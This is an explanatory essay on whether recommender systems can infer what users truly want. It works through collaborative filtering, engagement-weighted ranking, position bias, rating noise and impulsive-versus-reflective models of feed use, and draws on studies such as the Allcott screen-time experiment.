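# Can Recommender Systems Learn What Users Truly Want? The Limits of Inferred Preferences

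## How recommenders infer preferences, and the claim that better inference is enough

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as videos, posts or products, for a particular user. Such systems fill the YouTube home page, the TikTok feed and the product rows on Amazon, and billions of people use them. *Beyond Personalization* (Neidhardt, 2026) cites a 2018 report that recommendations drive more than 70 percent of viewing time on YouTube.

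Few users tell recommender systems in detail what they want to see, so the systems infer it, mostly from behaviour. These inferences shape what people go on to read, watch and buy. Critics see this as a threat to autonomy, meaning governing one's life by one's own desires and reasons. In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) starts from two conditions that virtually all theories of autonomy share, liberty (independence from controlling influences) and agency (the capacity for intentional action). Varshney argues that recommenders reduce liberty because they steer behaviour, and that they often reduce agency because people rarely give informed consent and usually have to accept the terms as offered or go without.

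One optimistic view is that the problem is poor inference. On this view, a feed that showed people what they really want would serve their autonomy, and richer data and better models will eventually produce such a feed. How far improving inference can solve the problem depends partly on how recommenders infer preferences.

### How a feed selects and orders videos

Suppose a user, Ruth, opens a video app that has about a billion videos and room to show her ten. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs the usual process from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation filters first remove videos that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough program then cuts the remainder to about 500 candidates. A slower, more accurate model scores each candidate, and a last step reorders the top of the list so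 that Ruth does not get ten similar videos. Engineers call the final list a slate.

To pick candidates, the system needs some measure of how well a video fits Ruth. It stores a profile of her, which is a list of numbers (a vector) learned from her past behaviour, and it stores a vector of the same length for every video. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the simplest model of this kind, which they used in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The predicted liking is the dot product of the user's vector p and the item's vector q. One multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results:

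predicted liking = p · q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and that the first happens to correspond to practical instruction and the second to celebrity gossip. Ruth's profile is (0.9, 0.4).

- A bread-baking lesson at (1.0, 0.1) gets 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.94.
- A gossip clip at (0.1, 1.2) gets 0.09 + 0.48 = 0.57.
- A football recap at (−0.5, 0.2) gets −0.45 + 0.08 = −0.37, and drops out.

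In practice nobody assigns such meanings to the positions. A computer finds the numbers, typically 20 to 100 per user and item in Koren and colleagues' account, by fitting them to ratings that people have already given. It looks for the vectors that minimise

Σ (r − p · q)² + λ(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²)

where r is a known rating, the sum runs over all known ratings, and the second term penalises large numbers so that the model does not fit the quirks of its sample. Some positions turn out to be readable afterwards. In the Netflix data, the most important one ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end to serious dramas with strong female leads at the other.

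This method is a form of collaborative filtering, which uses other people's records to make predictions about Ruth. If users who watched the same baking videos as Ruth also watched a pottery channel, the system will score pottery videos highly for her even if she has never watched one. No one needs to have analysed what baking and pottery have in common.

At the ranking stage, a model makes several forecasts for each candidate instead of producing a single number for liking. It estimates how likely Ruth is to like the candidate, comment on it or share it, and how long she will watch. The platform multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on authenticity, gives a simplified formula based on Thorburn and colleagues' account. The formula weights a like at 1, a comment at 3, a share at 10 and expected viewing time at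 4, and subtracts penalties for things like clickbait. The forecasts below are invented, with viewing time in minutes.

| | Weight | Bread lesson | Gossip clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probability of a share | 10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Expected minutes watched | 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Probability that it is clickbait | −10 | 0 | 0.10 |
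| **Score** | | **3.76** | **4.23** |

The gossip clip is ranked first, although Ruth is four times as likely to press "like" on the bread lesson. If the platform lowers the weight on viewing time from 4 to 1, the bread lesson scores higher, 1.36 to 0.63, even though the forecasts about Ruth haven't changed. The order of a feed therefore depends on both the forecasts and a decision about how much each kind of behaviour should count. Thorburn and colleagues report that YouTube prioritises watch time, and TikTok prioritises retention and time spent in the app. Some companies let an algorithm choose the weights to raise one overriding measure, such as the share of users who come back.

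Large platforms still work this way. The social network X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed, which finds posts from unfamiliar accounts by dot product. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, then predicts fifteen possible actions, from replying and reposting to blocking the author. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. X says it has removed every hand-made feature, so the model estimates relevance from the user's history of engagement. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out that X gave the formula but withheld the weights when this code first came out.

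Ruth watches the gossip clip to the end. The system had predicted 0.57 and records a 1, so the error is 0.43. The standard learning rule shifts her profile in the direction of the clip's vector, in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.1, and leaving out the penalty term, her profile moves from (0.900, 0.400) to (0.904, 0.452), and the predicted liking for a similar clip rises to 0.63. The system uses the new profile to choose the next slate, and Ruth's response to that slate becomes new data. Neidhardt notes that this loop can reinforce even small preferences.

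### Behaviour, preference and prediction

Engineers who record a finished video as a 1 are already interpreting behaviour as a sign of preference. They call this kind of data implicit feedback. Koren and colleagues list purchases, browsing history, search patterns and even mouse movements as examples. Explicit feedback, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up, is easier to interpret but scarce, because each person rates only a tiny share of what is on offer. Implicit feedback accumulates even when people rate nothing.

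Economists make a related distinction between revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person chooses or does, and stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. Ashton and Franklin (2022) trace the idea of revealed preference to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938 in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. Stafford uses his own taste in music as an example in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*. The music he says he likes is his stated preference, and the record of what he plays is his revealed preference.

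Most feeds rely heavily on revealed preferences, which they infer from engagement. Engagement is the activity that a platform measures, predicts and rewards, such as likes, comments, shares and time spent. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten types of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe such ranking as optimising for revealed preferences, because it treats engagement with an item as a sign that the user wants to see it. A platform can also survey its users and rank by their answers.

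Recommender models learn from past engagement, as Thorburn and colleagues explain, and their objective is predictive accuracy. The word "preference" suggests more than they are trained to find. The platform records within minutes whether Ruth watches the gossip clip, and engineers can check the prediction against that record. The log doesn't show whether she wanted to spend her evening that way, so a model could predict every tap without establishing what she wanted. An old friend might predict her taps badly and still know quite well what she wants from an evening. Inferring that she wants the clip because she will watch it requires a further assumption about how behaviour and preference are connected.

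### The hopeful claim

People can be hopeful about better inference and still criticise existing feeds. *Design Sketches* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, says that feeds built for engagement often show people things they would not, on reflection, want to give their attention to. It describes a replacement that would model each user's preferences from several sources, so that no single measure could dominate. The system would record what draws users in, ask them a few days later which items had been worthwhile, and occasionally interview them at greater length. Users could also say in plain words what they were in the mood for. Forethought thinks a basic version is already possible, though it doubts that people can always tell which content did them good.

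Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues suggest in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* that agents built on language models could match content to users' preferences while better respecting their autonomy. Ashton and Franklin want recommenders to learn meta-preferences, which are users' preferences about their own preferences. They say such a system could come closer to what users want and also respect their autonomy.

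In its strongest form the hopeful claim is an argument with four premises:

1. People have determinate true preferences.
2. Enough data reveals those preferences.
3. A recommender can keep up with them as they change.
4. Satisfying them is all that autonomy requires of a recommender.

In this argument, a true preference is whatever a recommender should satisfy to give people what they really want. Accounts differ on what that is. Ruth's true preferences are determinate if there is a fact about what she wants before any system tries to measure it. If all four premises hold, a recommender can threaten her autonomy only through a gap between her profile and her true preferences, and closing that gap is an engineering problem.

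Everyday life seems to support the idea that there are facts about what people truly want. People buy their relatives the wrong presents, and "wrong" makes sense only if some other present would have been right. Ruth can look back on her evening and say that gossip was not what she wanted. Much of economics and AI research builds on the same idea. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls this outlook "preferentist" and aims to move beyond it. One preferentist thesis is that human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, can represent those preferences. Collaborative filtering lends some support, because a hundred numbers fitted to someone's old ratings could not predict new ones if people's choices had no stable pattern. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, write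 that the dominant narrative in the field is that recommenders estimate preferences to find good items for users, but they argue that the field has no coherent theory of welfare to support this narrative.

Stafford describes a familiar argument for trusting what people do over what they say. People say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger, or say they want independent bookshops and then buy online, so, the argument goes, their actions must be the better guide. Any single action is a noisy guide, but modellers have ways to deal with noise. Koren and colleagues give the example of Joe, a harsh critic who rates films 0.3 stars below the average user. If the average film gets 3.7 stars and *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than that, the model predicts 3.9 from Joe before considering his taste, and treats only the difference between his actual rating and 3.9 as evidence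 of taste. Their model can also give a repeated action more weight than a single one, since people may watch something once for reasons unrelated to preference. Data can also include more than clicks, so someone who believes better inference is enough can answer every complaint about a particular signal by adding another, as Forethought does with its delayed ratings and interviews.

Engineers have accounted for changing tastes since at least 2009, when Koren and colleagues made the user's vector a function of time. Their model could represent a fan of psychological thrillers who became a fan of crime dramas a year later. X fetches a user's recent engagements each time the user requests the feed. TikTok gets feedback from every quick swipe and every rewatch, and Neidhardt says it can adapt surprisingly quickly. Ruth's video app has more recent information about her tastes than a friend who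 last saw her in the spring. The app can adjust when her taste changes without data on the reason, as long as it detects the change.

One of several philosophical arguments for the link to autonomy draws on Harry Frankfurt's work on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Ruth may want gossip and also want not to want it. Brown, following Frankfurt, holds that part of being authentic is "volitional alignment", which means acting on the desires one endorses on reflection. A recommender with an accurate record of both of Ruth's desires could put the bread lesson first and help her live as she means to. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* similarly suggests that recommendations could arguably enhance autonomy where they bring people's decisions closer to their true selves and interests, as health recommenders might.

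Another argument that better inference is enough draws on John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* describes and disputes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's reading of Mill, in which people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. If that is the only reason to leave the choice to Ruth, it weakens once a system has better information about her than she has.

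A defender can also answer Varshney's worry about liberty by arguing that it is hard to say a recommender controls Ruth if it only leads her to what she already wants. Many readers let a librarian they trust pick their next novel, and nobody thinks they have given up control of their lives.

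## Why clicks, watch time and ratings can misreport what a person likes

The second premise of the hopeful argument is that enough data reveals people's true preferences. That depends on the kind of error in the data. If Ruth's bathroom scales vary randomly by up to a kilo either way, she can average many readings and get close to her weight. If they always read two kilos too high, the average of a thousand readings will be precise but still two kilos too high. Behavioural records and ratings contain both kinds of error, so collecting more of them corrects only some of the mistakes about Ruth.

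### One view, many possible reasons

Suppose Ruth scrolls past a bread lesson and then stops for twelve seconds at a gossip clip. Brown lists six explanations for a view like this, which in Ruth's case would be:

- She enjoys gossip clips and wants more of them.
- The clip caught her eye, but she has no preference between gossip and bread lessons.
- The clip caught her eye, but she thinks gossip is a waste of time and would rather have bread lessons.
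- The clip caught her eye, but she thinks both are a waste of time and would rather watch something else.
- She wasn't watching, because her husband had started talking to her.
- She hated the clip, watched it anyway and wants no more like it.

The app records twelve seconds in all six cases.

Brown takes the underlying argument from the economist Amartya Sen, who denied in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and "Rational Fools" (1977) that an observer can work out people's preferences from their actions alone. In Brown's example, someone lighting a cigarette may be enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack, and both look the same from outside. Sen thought an observer would need other sources too, including introspection and discussion. The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces his complaint that economists give a person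 a single preference ordering and expect it to represent her interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual choices.

A revealed-preference theorist can reply that the word "preference" was never meant to cover so much. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that the theory starts from choice and treats a preference ordering as a formal description of it, with no reference to motive. On that definition, the app is correct when it records that Ruth prefers gossip. But the hopeful argument works only if preferences are what Ruth really wants, not just a summary of what she does.

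More data of the same kind can't settle which explanation is right. Suppose Ruth stops at 60 of every 100 gossip clips. She might enjoy all 60, or she might enjoy 20 and stop at the other 40 because of their lurid thumbnails. With data from another thousand clips, the app could estimate the 60 percent more accurately, but it still couldn't determine what share of those clips she enjoys.

Video length also distorts both watch time and completion rate. If Ruth watches one minute of a ten-minute bread lesson and all of a fifteen-second joke, the lesson scores higher on watch time (60 seconds to 15) and the joke scores higher on completion (100 percent to 10). Very short views are ambiguous too. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) compares videos that users had reported with videos they had not, and finds that in both groups the share of the video watched is most often near zero.

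Behaviour is still evidence of what people like. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video app that asked viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Their answers correlated strongly with behaviour such as likes and viewing time. However, the question appeared only after someone had watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so the result leaves out people who swiped away at once.

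*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Google tested on YouTube Shorts, its short-video feed. One part of the model sees only the video's length, the context of the session and the user's general habits, with no information about whether the video suits the user. On a standard accuracy score for rare events, where higher is better, that part alone scored 0.186 at predicting likes. A second part, meant to capture preference, scored 0.072 alone, and the two together scored 0.319. The second part's score somewhat understates its value, because the engineers trained it to explain only what the first part could not. Even so, much of what predicts a like has nothing to do with the match between person and video. For skips, the second part scored higher, at 0.502 compared with 0.184 for the first.

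The preference part of the model describes each view with three numbers: how much the user consumed, how actively she responded, and whether her response was positive or negative. The engineers left the second number out of the final ranking because a tendency to respond isn't evidence of liking. In a 14-day test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 percent, though Chang and colleagues do not define that measure.

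Their model separates enjoyment from consumption only because they built in assumptions about which signals reflect each. Otherwise, a program could mix the three numbers in many ways and predict behaviour equally well. To prevent this, the engineers decided in advance which kinds of feedback each number could help predict, and used signals such as dislikes and survey answers to set which end of the third number counts as positive. Economists who model mixed motives also need such assumptions. *Revealed Preferences with Plural Motives* (Silva-Leander and Seth, 2017) adds assumptions about unobservable motives to extend the standard theory to people who act from both self-interest and moral concern.

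Even when Ruth watches a bread lesson purely because she enjoys it, her watching doesn't show what she enjoys about it. It could be the bread, the presenter or the quiet kitchen. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, point out that people form preferences over the features of items rather than the items themselves. More data can help if it is varied. Ruth's reactions will start to separate her liking for the presenter from her liking for bread if she also sees him making soup and a stranger making bread, but they never will if he presents every bread video in her feed.

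### People choose among what they notice

Ruth can click only on videos she notices, and the platform largely decides which ones those are. Items near the top of a list get a disproportionate share of clicks regardless of relevance, according to an abstract by Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva in *Accepted Contributions* (2026), the list of papers at RecSys, the field's main conference. Engineers call this position bias.

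The usual correction assumes that

P(click) = P(notice) × P(click, given notice)

Suppose an app puts two items on a page that 100 people open. All 100 notice item A and 10 click on it. Only 30 notice item B, which is further down, and 6 click on it. By raw clicks A is ahead, 10 to 6. To correct for position, an engineer divides each item's clicks by the chance that a user notices it:

- Item A: 10 ÷ 1.0 = 10
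- Item B: 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20

The order reverses. If everyone had noticed both items, B would have had about 20 clicks to A's 10.

Part of the remaining uncertainty is sampling error. Because only 30 people noticed B, the estimate of 20 has a standard error of about 7, which would fall to about 2 with ten times as many users.

The correction also assumes that the 30 people who noticed B resemble the 70 who did not. People who scroll further down may be more patient, or may have disliked everything at the top. If so, a larger sample of them would have the same bias. A platform can avoid this problem by placing items in random positions for some users.

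Even with perfect figures, the method measures only how many people would click if they noticed the item. B would still get 20 if its thumbnail were misleading and all six people who clicked regretted it. Correcting for position removes one reason clicks and liking differ, but those in Brown's list remain.

An engineer must also know how likely people are to notice each position, which depends on the layout. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026) reports that people focus on the top left of a regular grid but on the middle of an image search page, where rows are uneven. Streaming services use carousels, rows of titles that the user swipes sideways. *Riding the Carousel* (2025), an eye-tracking analysis, found that people start at the top left and favour the top two rows, even when the rows are in random order.

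Eye tracking has also cast doubt on the formula's assumption that once people notice an item, only the item itself, not its position, affects whether they click. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, tested this with recordings of 87 people choosing films from a page like Netflix's. Each page had ten rows of fifteen films, and the analysis covered 2,375 pages with one click on each. They counted a film as noticed if someone's gaze rested on it for at least 60 milliseconds. Click rates among noticed films implied that the assumption does not hold in carousels. However, each row listed films in order of popularity, so films further along a row differed in popularity as well as position. If Kang and colleagues are right, dividing by the chance that an item is noticed leaves some position bias, and the same film could get different corrected scores in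 different positions.

Statistical corrections can adjust for what an earlier system showed, but they cannot correctly assess a relevant item that the user never encountered. For an item that no one has seen, the calculation would require dividing zero by zero. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, regard this as the core problem in evaluating recommenders from past data.

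People also choose for themselves what to watch and rate. MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender at the University of Minnesota, asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that members later rated 10.2 percent of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6 percent of those they had expected to give one star. Ratings therefore come mostly from people who expected to enjoy the film. Chen and colleagues corrected for this as in the example above, weighting each rating by the inverse of the chance that the member would give one. Because members rarely rated obscure films, the weights balanced well only for films that already had at least 195 ratings.

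### People rate the same film differently

A star rating avoids some of these problems, since Ruth gives it deliberately and can give a low one. But the same user rates the same item differently on different occasions, as Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) showed in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, one of the first studies of this inconsistency in recommender systems. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) describes a later experiment in which 67 people watched trailers for films and television shows and rated five of them five times each, with other trailers in between as distractions, for a total of 1,675 ratings.

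*Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (2017) compared three recommenders using ratings from people who rated the same trailers several times. Participants could not reproduce their own ratings, which varied around a central value. One recommender could rank best or worst depending on which round of ratings the researchers used, even though the people and trailers were the same.

Chen and colleagues recently found 1,444 cases in ordinary use of MovieLens where a member had rated the same film twice, typically three years apart. The two ratings were identical in 49 percent of cases, and their correlation was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. Some of the differences may reflect real changes in taste.

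Random inconsistency in people's ratings limits how accurately any recommender can predict them. Suppose each rating is a person's settled opinion plus a random deviation with variance σ². Even a system that knew the settled opinion exactly would have an average squared error of σ². Researchers call this limit the magic barrier, which *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* defines as the lowest error to expect from any recommendation algorithm.

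The barrier applies to predicting a single rating. A system can still estimate Ruth's settled opinion closely by averaging her ratings, because the mean of n independent ratings has a variance of σ²/n. Four ratings of the same film would halve the typical error, but people quickly tire of rating the same thing. In *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017), 110 people rated 220 photographs, five of which kept reappearing. The ratings were stable from the second round to the fourth but became significantly more scattered in the fifth, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. Averaging over many different films is easier, and a profile that draws on hundreds of ratings already does this.

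This noise probably isn't the main obstacle. If the 0.86 reflects a fixed opinion plus equal noise on each occasion, a perfect estimate of that opinion would have a correlation of about √0.86, or 0.93, with a new rating. For a different set of films, which members had not yet seen, predictions from the recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained had correlations of between 0.54 and 0.59 with members' ratings.

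Other faults in ratings don't average out. In the data behind *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023), a song's rating depended more on who was rating than on the song. A platform can largely correct for that by subtracting each person's average, as Koren and colleagues did for the harsh critic Joe. The spacing between stars is harder to correct for, because collecting more ratings doesn't reveal it. Said and colleagues repeat a complaint from 2011 that stars only rank items, yet researchers calculate as if the steps between them were equal. Suppose Ruth rates two films twice each. She gives the first film three stars both times, and gives the other film one star and then five. Both films average three stars, but that means she likes them equally only if the difference in liking between one star and three is the same as between three and five.

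### One profile for several moods or several people

Chen and colleagues divide a rating into four components: the film's general appeal, the member's generosity with stars, the match between member and film, and the occasion, which includes the mood, the company and the evening. They treat the occasion as noise that no one can predict before the viewing.

Some of the variation in what a person likes follows a pattern. If Ruth wants something calm before bed and something loud while she cleans, one average profile will suit neither occasion. In *Leveraging Descriptions of Emotional Preferences in Recommender Systems*, Hasan and Bunescu (2025) observe that liking is only one of many emotional responses to an item, and propose letting users say which response they want, even one as specific as being "pleasantly surprised by the conclusion".

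Shared accounts cause a more obvious version of the same problem. Suppose Ruth shares an account with her son. If the first number stands for baking and the second for cartoons, her taste is (1, 0) and his is (0, 1). They use the app equally and both see both kinds of video, but each watches only their own kind. The app records that the account watches half the videos of each kind and assigns it a profile of (0.5, 0.5). It then scores three videos by their dot product with this profile.

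| | Ruth alone | Her son alone | Blended profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread lesson (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Action cartoon (0, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cartoon about a bakery (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.8** |

The app puts the bakery cartoon first for both of them, although neither would choose it first. More viewing of the same kind only reinforces the app's estimate of (0.5, 0.5). Data on the time of day or the device, for example, would help if Ruth watches on her phone at night and her son watches on the television after school. The app would then need two profiles and a way to tell which one applies.

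### Judging Ruth by people who resemble her

When the app has few records of Ruth, it relies on other people's. The penalty for large numbers in the fitting formula has this effect. Take a simple version in which each user has one number, p, and the program applies the penalty λ once per user. If Ruth has given n ratings that are on average m stars above other people's, the best fit is

p = m × n / (n + λ)

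With λ at 10, the model uses 17 percent of Ruth's observed difference from the crowd after two ratings, and 90 percent after ninety. Discounting the difference is sensible, since two ratings might be a fluke, and the error this causes shrinks as she uses the app.

Chen and colleagues measured how much a person's own records help predict their ratings. When they updated a standard model only once a month, its predictions had a correlation of 0.42 with members' later ratings. The correlation rose to 0.54 when they added everything each member had rated up to the time of each prediction. Nearly a third of the ratings came from members with no recorded ratings before the month began. The same model reached 0.70 on a separate set of older, widely rated films with much heavier users, though those films and members also differed in other ways.

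More records of other people help less. Suppose 90 percent of users with Ruth's history enjoy pottery videos and she is one of the 10 percent who do not. Data from a million more users would make the 90 percent figure more exact but wouldn't reveal which group she belongs to. Ruth can correct this mistake by skipping the pottery videos the app shows her. The opposite mistake is harder to correct. If Ruth would enjoy jazz but only 5 percent of users with her history do, the app may never show her any, so she can't correct it. As Chen and colleagues put it, a recommender learns the part of a person's taste that has already appeared in her ratings.

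Generalising from similar people is often reasonable. Chen and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and others, in which people predicted how much they would enjoy an event more accurately from a stranger's reaction to it than from information about the event itself. Brown cites the view that someone deciding whether to have a child may rationally ask how parenthood has gone for people with similar lives and personalities.

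But the system may use the wrong group, and the user usually can't tell which one it used. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women, mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. Unaware of this, she concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to see less of her relatives. More data about Farah could correct the mistake if the system gave it enough weight and she had the chance to respond to other kinds of posts, but more data about Whitechapel would not.

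Standard tests may not reveal such mistakes. Said and colleagues note that researchers usually score a recommender on whether it can find the items users found in the past, however they came across them, and not on whether it could have found them better ones. If Farah clicked on the conservative posts because they filled her feed, a model that predicts those clicks still gets a good score.

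## Why behaviour alone cannot tell a preference from an impulse

One of Brown's possible explanations for a twelve-second view is that Ruth watched a gossip clip even though she thinks gossip is a waste of time. If people often act against their own judgement, a feed that learns from their behaviour will learn their impulses along with their preferences.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a feed to the host of a party. When a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, the host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, even though she is hoping someone will take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, a refill would probably be welcome. Kleinberg and colleagues find that even a platform that, like the host, aims only to make people happy can serve its users badly if it assumes that their behaviour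 shows what they want.

### A user with two selves

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, which they call system 1 and system 2. The impulsive self responds only to the item on the screen. If it likes the item, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, allowing for the time the impulsive self is likely to waste.

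Four numbers describe the user and the feed:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as that self is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could do instead in the same time, such as sleep.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

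A session starts with a stretch in which the reflective self is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but it can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them costs W, because the user gives up something else and gets nothing of value in return. Adding the two stretches together gives

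expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app and the session length is zero.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and compare two feeds.

| | q | p | Items while interested | Items in overrun | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreish feed | 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | **10** | 5 − 5 = **0** |
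| Satisfying feed | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | **10** | 10 − 0 = **10** |

A platform that measures average session length gets the same result from both feeds, although one of them is worth nothing to its users.

These two feeds would differ in how widely session lengths vary around the average, so an analyst who knew the model could tell them apart with enough sessions. But some pairs of feeds produce the same mix of long and short sessions, however many the platform records. Session length depends on p and q in the same way, so exchanging their values changes nothing the platform can measure within a session. With q at 5/6 and p at 0.8, Ruth is interested for six items and overruns by four, so the session is worth 2. With the values exchanged, as in the moreish feed, it is worth 0.

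### Engagement that rises until the user quits

Suppose a platform starts with q at 0.8 and p at 0, then runs a series of tests that make its videos increasingly moreish without changing their value.

| p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | (would be −0.67) |

When a platform tests increasingly moreish content, every test except the last looks like a success. Sessions double in length while their value to the user falls to nothing, and then the user's reflective self stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. This is because, as long as the user still gets something out of the app, the platform can gain more time by making its content slightly more moreish. They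 connect this result with people, often among the heaviest users, who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

The break is sharp because users in the model correctly estimate what a visit will be worth to them. A real user might take months to notice that she was getting nothing from an app, and the platform's figures would look good the whole time.

Making content more moreish isn't always bad. A funny presenter might make bread lessons both harder to stop watching and more valuable. If value v rises with moreishness p, say as v = 2 + 0.8p, utility rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9. Session length increases over the whole range.

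Engagement can also be misleading when no impulse is involved. Suppose p is 0 and a platform can offer Ruth a bread course in short, dense videos (v = 3, q = 0.5) or the same course padded out (v = 1.5, q = 0.8). She watches two videos of the dense version, which is worth 4 to her, and five of the padded one, which is worth 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions is worse for users than the best available content, it must be either more moreish or padded, meaning that it holds interest for longer but gives less per item.

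Their results also support trusting engagement in one case. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, a platform that maximises session length will do almost as well for its users as one that could measure their utility directly. Some feeds may meet these conditions, but a platform can't tell from session lengths whether its own feed does.

### Is the reflective self the real one?

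Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe such a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones and the impulsive self as an obstacle. Their conclusions about welfare depend on that choice. In the moreish feed, the five items of overrun count as a loss of 5 because the impulsive self's enjoyment counts for nothing. If its enjoyment of each of those items counted for 1, the loss would disappear and the session would be worth 5.

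There are good reasons to favour the reflective self. It considers the whole evening, including how tired Ruth will be at work, while the impulsive self considers one clip at a time. People also tend to agree with the reflective self afterwards, when they regret having stayed up.

But reflective choices can be unrealistic, or made to live up to an image. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) mention in *Recommendation and Temptation* that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's old DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually watched it on a fifteen-hour flight. Ordering the film was surely the more reflective act, yet it is hard to say that every evening spent on something lighter was a failure to do what this person really wanted. Someone who plans her time too strictly may even benefit from an occasional lapse. Frankfurt's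 second-order desires offer one way to decide which desires reflect what a person really wants. The two-selves model includes no argument for an answer to that question, and nobody can use the model to call a session good or bad without one.

### How much screen time people would rather avoid

The model doesn't specify how large the conflict is in practice. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured it in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Screen time alone couldn't distinguish the minutes people wanted to spend from those they didn't, so the economists changed what participants were able to do.

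Researchers gave a random group of participants the option of setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't override it immediately. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78 percent set ones that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Over twelve weeks, this group spent 22 minutes a day less on the six apps than the control group, a reduction of 16 percent. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. A person who already used her phone as much as she wanted would have little reason to pay for such limits.

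A second random treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, meaning that using an app less now reduces the desire to use it later.

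They then combined the two results in an economic model, in which weak self-control adds to today's use and, through habit, to tomorrow's. In this model, removing self-control problems altogether would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent. This figure depends on assumptions about how demand responds to prices and how quickly habits fade. It also assumes that the time limits removed self-control problems completely. If they did so only partly, the true figure would be higher. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and simply offering the feature would probably have had a smaller effect. The participants also volunteered early in the pandemic and were not representative of American adults.

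Many participants were far from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A platform therefore can't correct its data by discounting everyone's viewing by a third. The experiment also didn't identify which videos people would rather have skipped.

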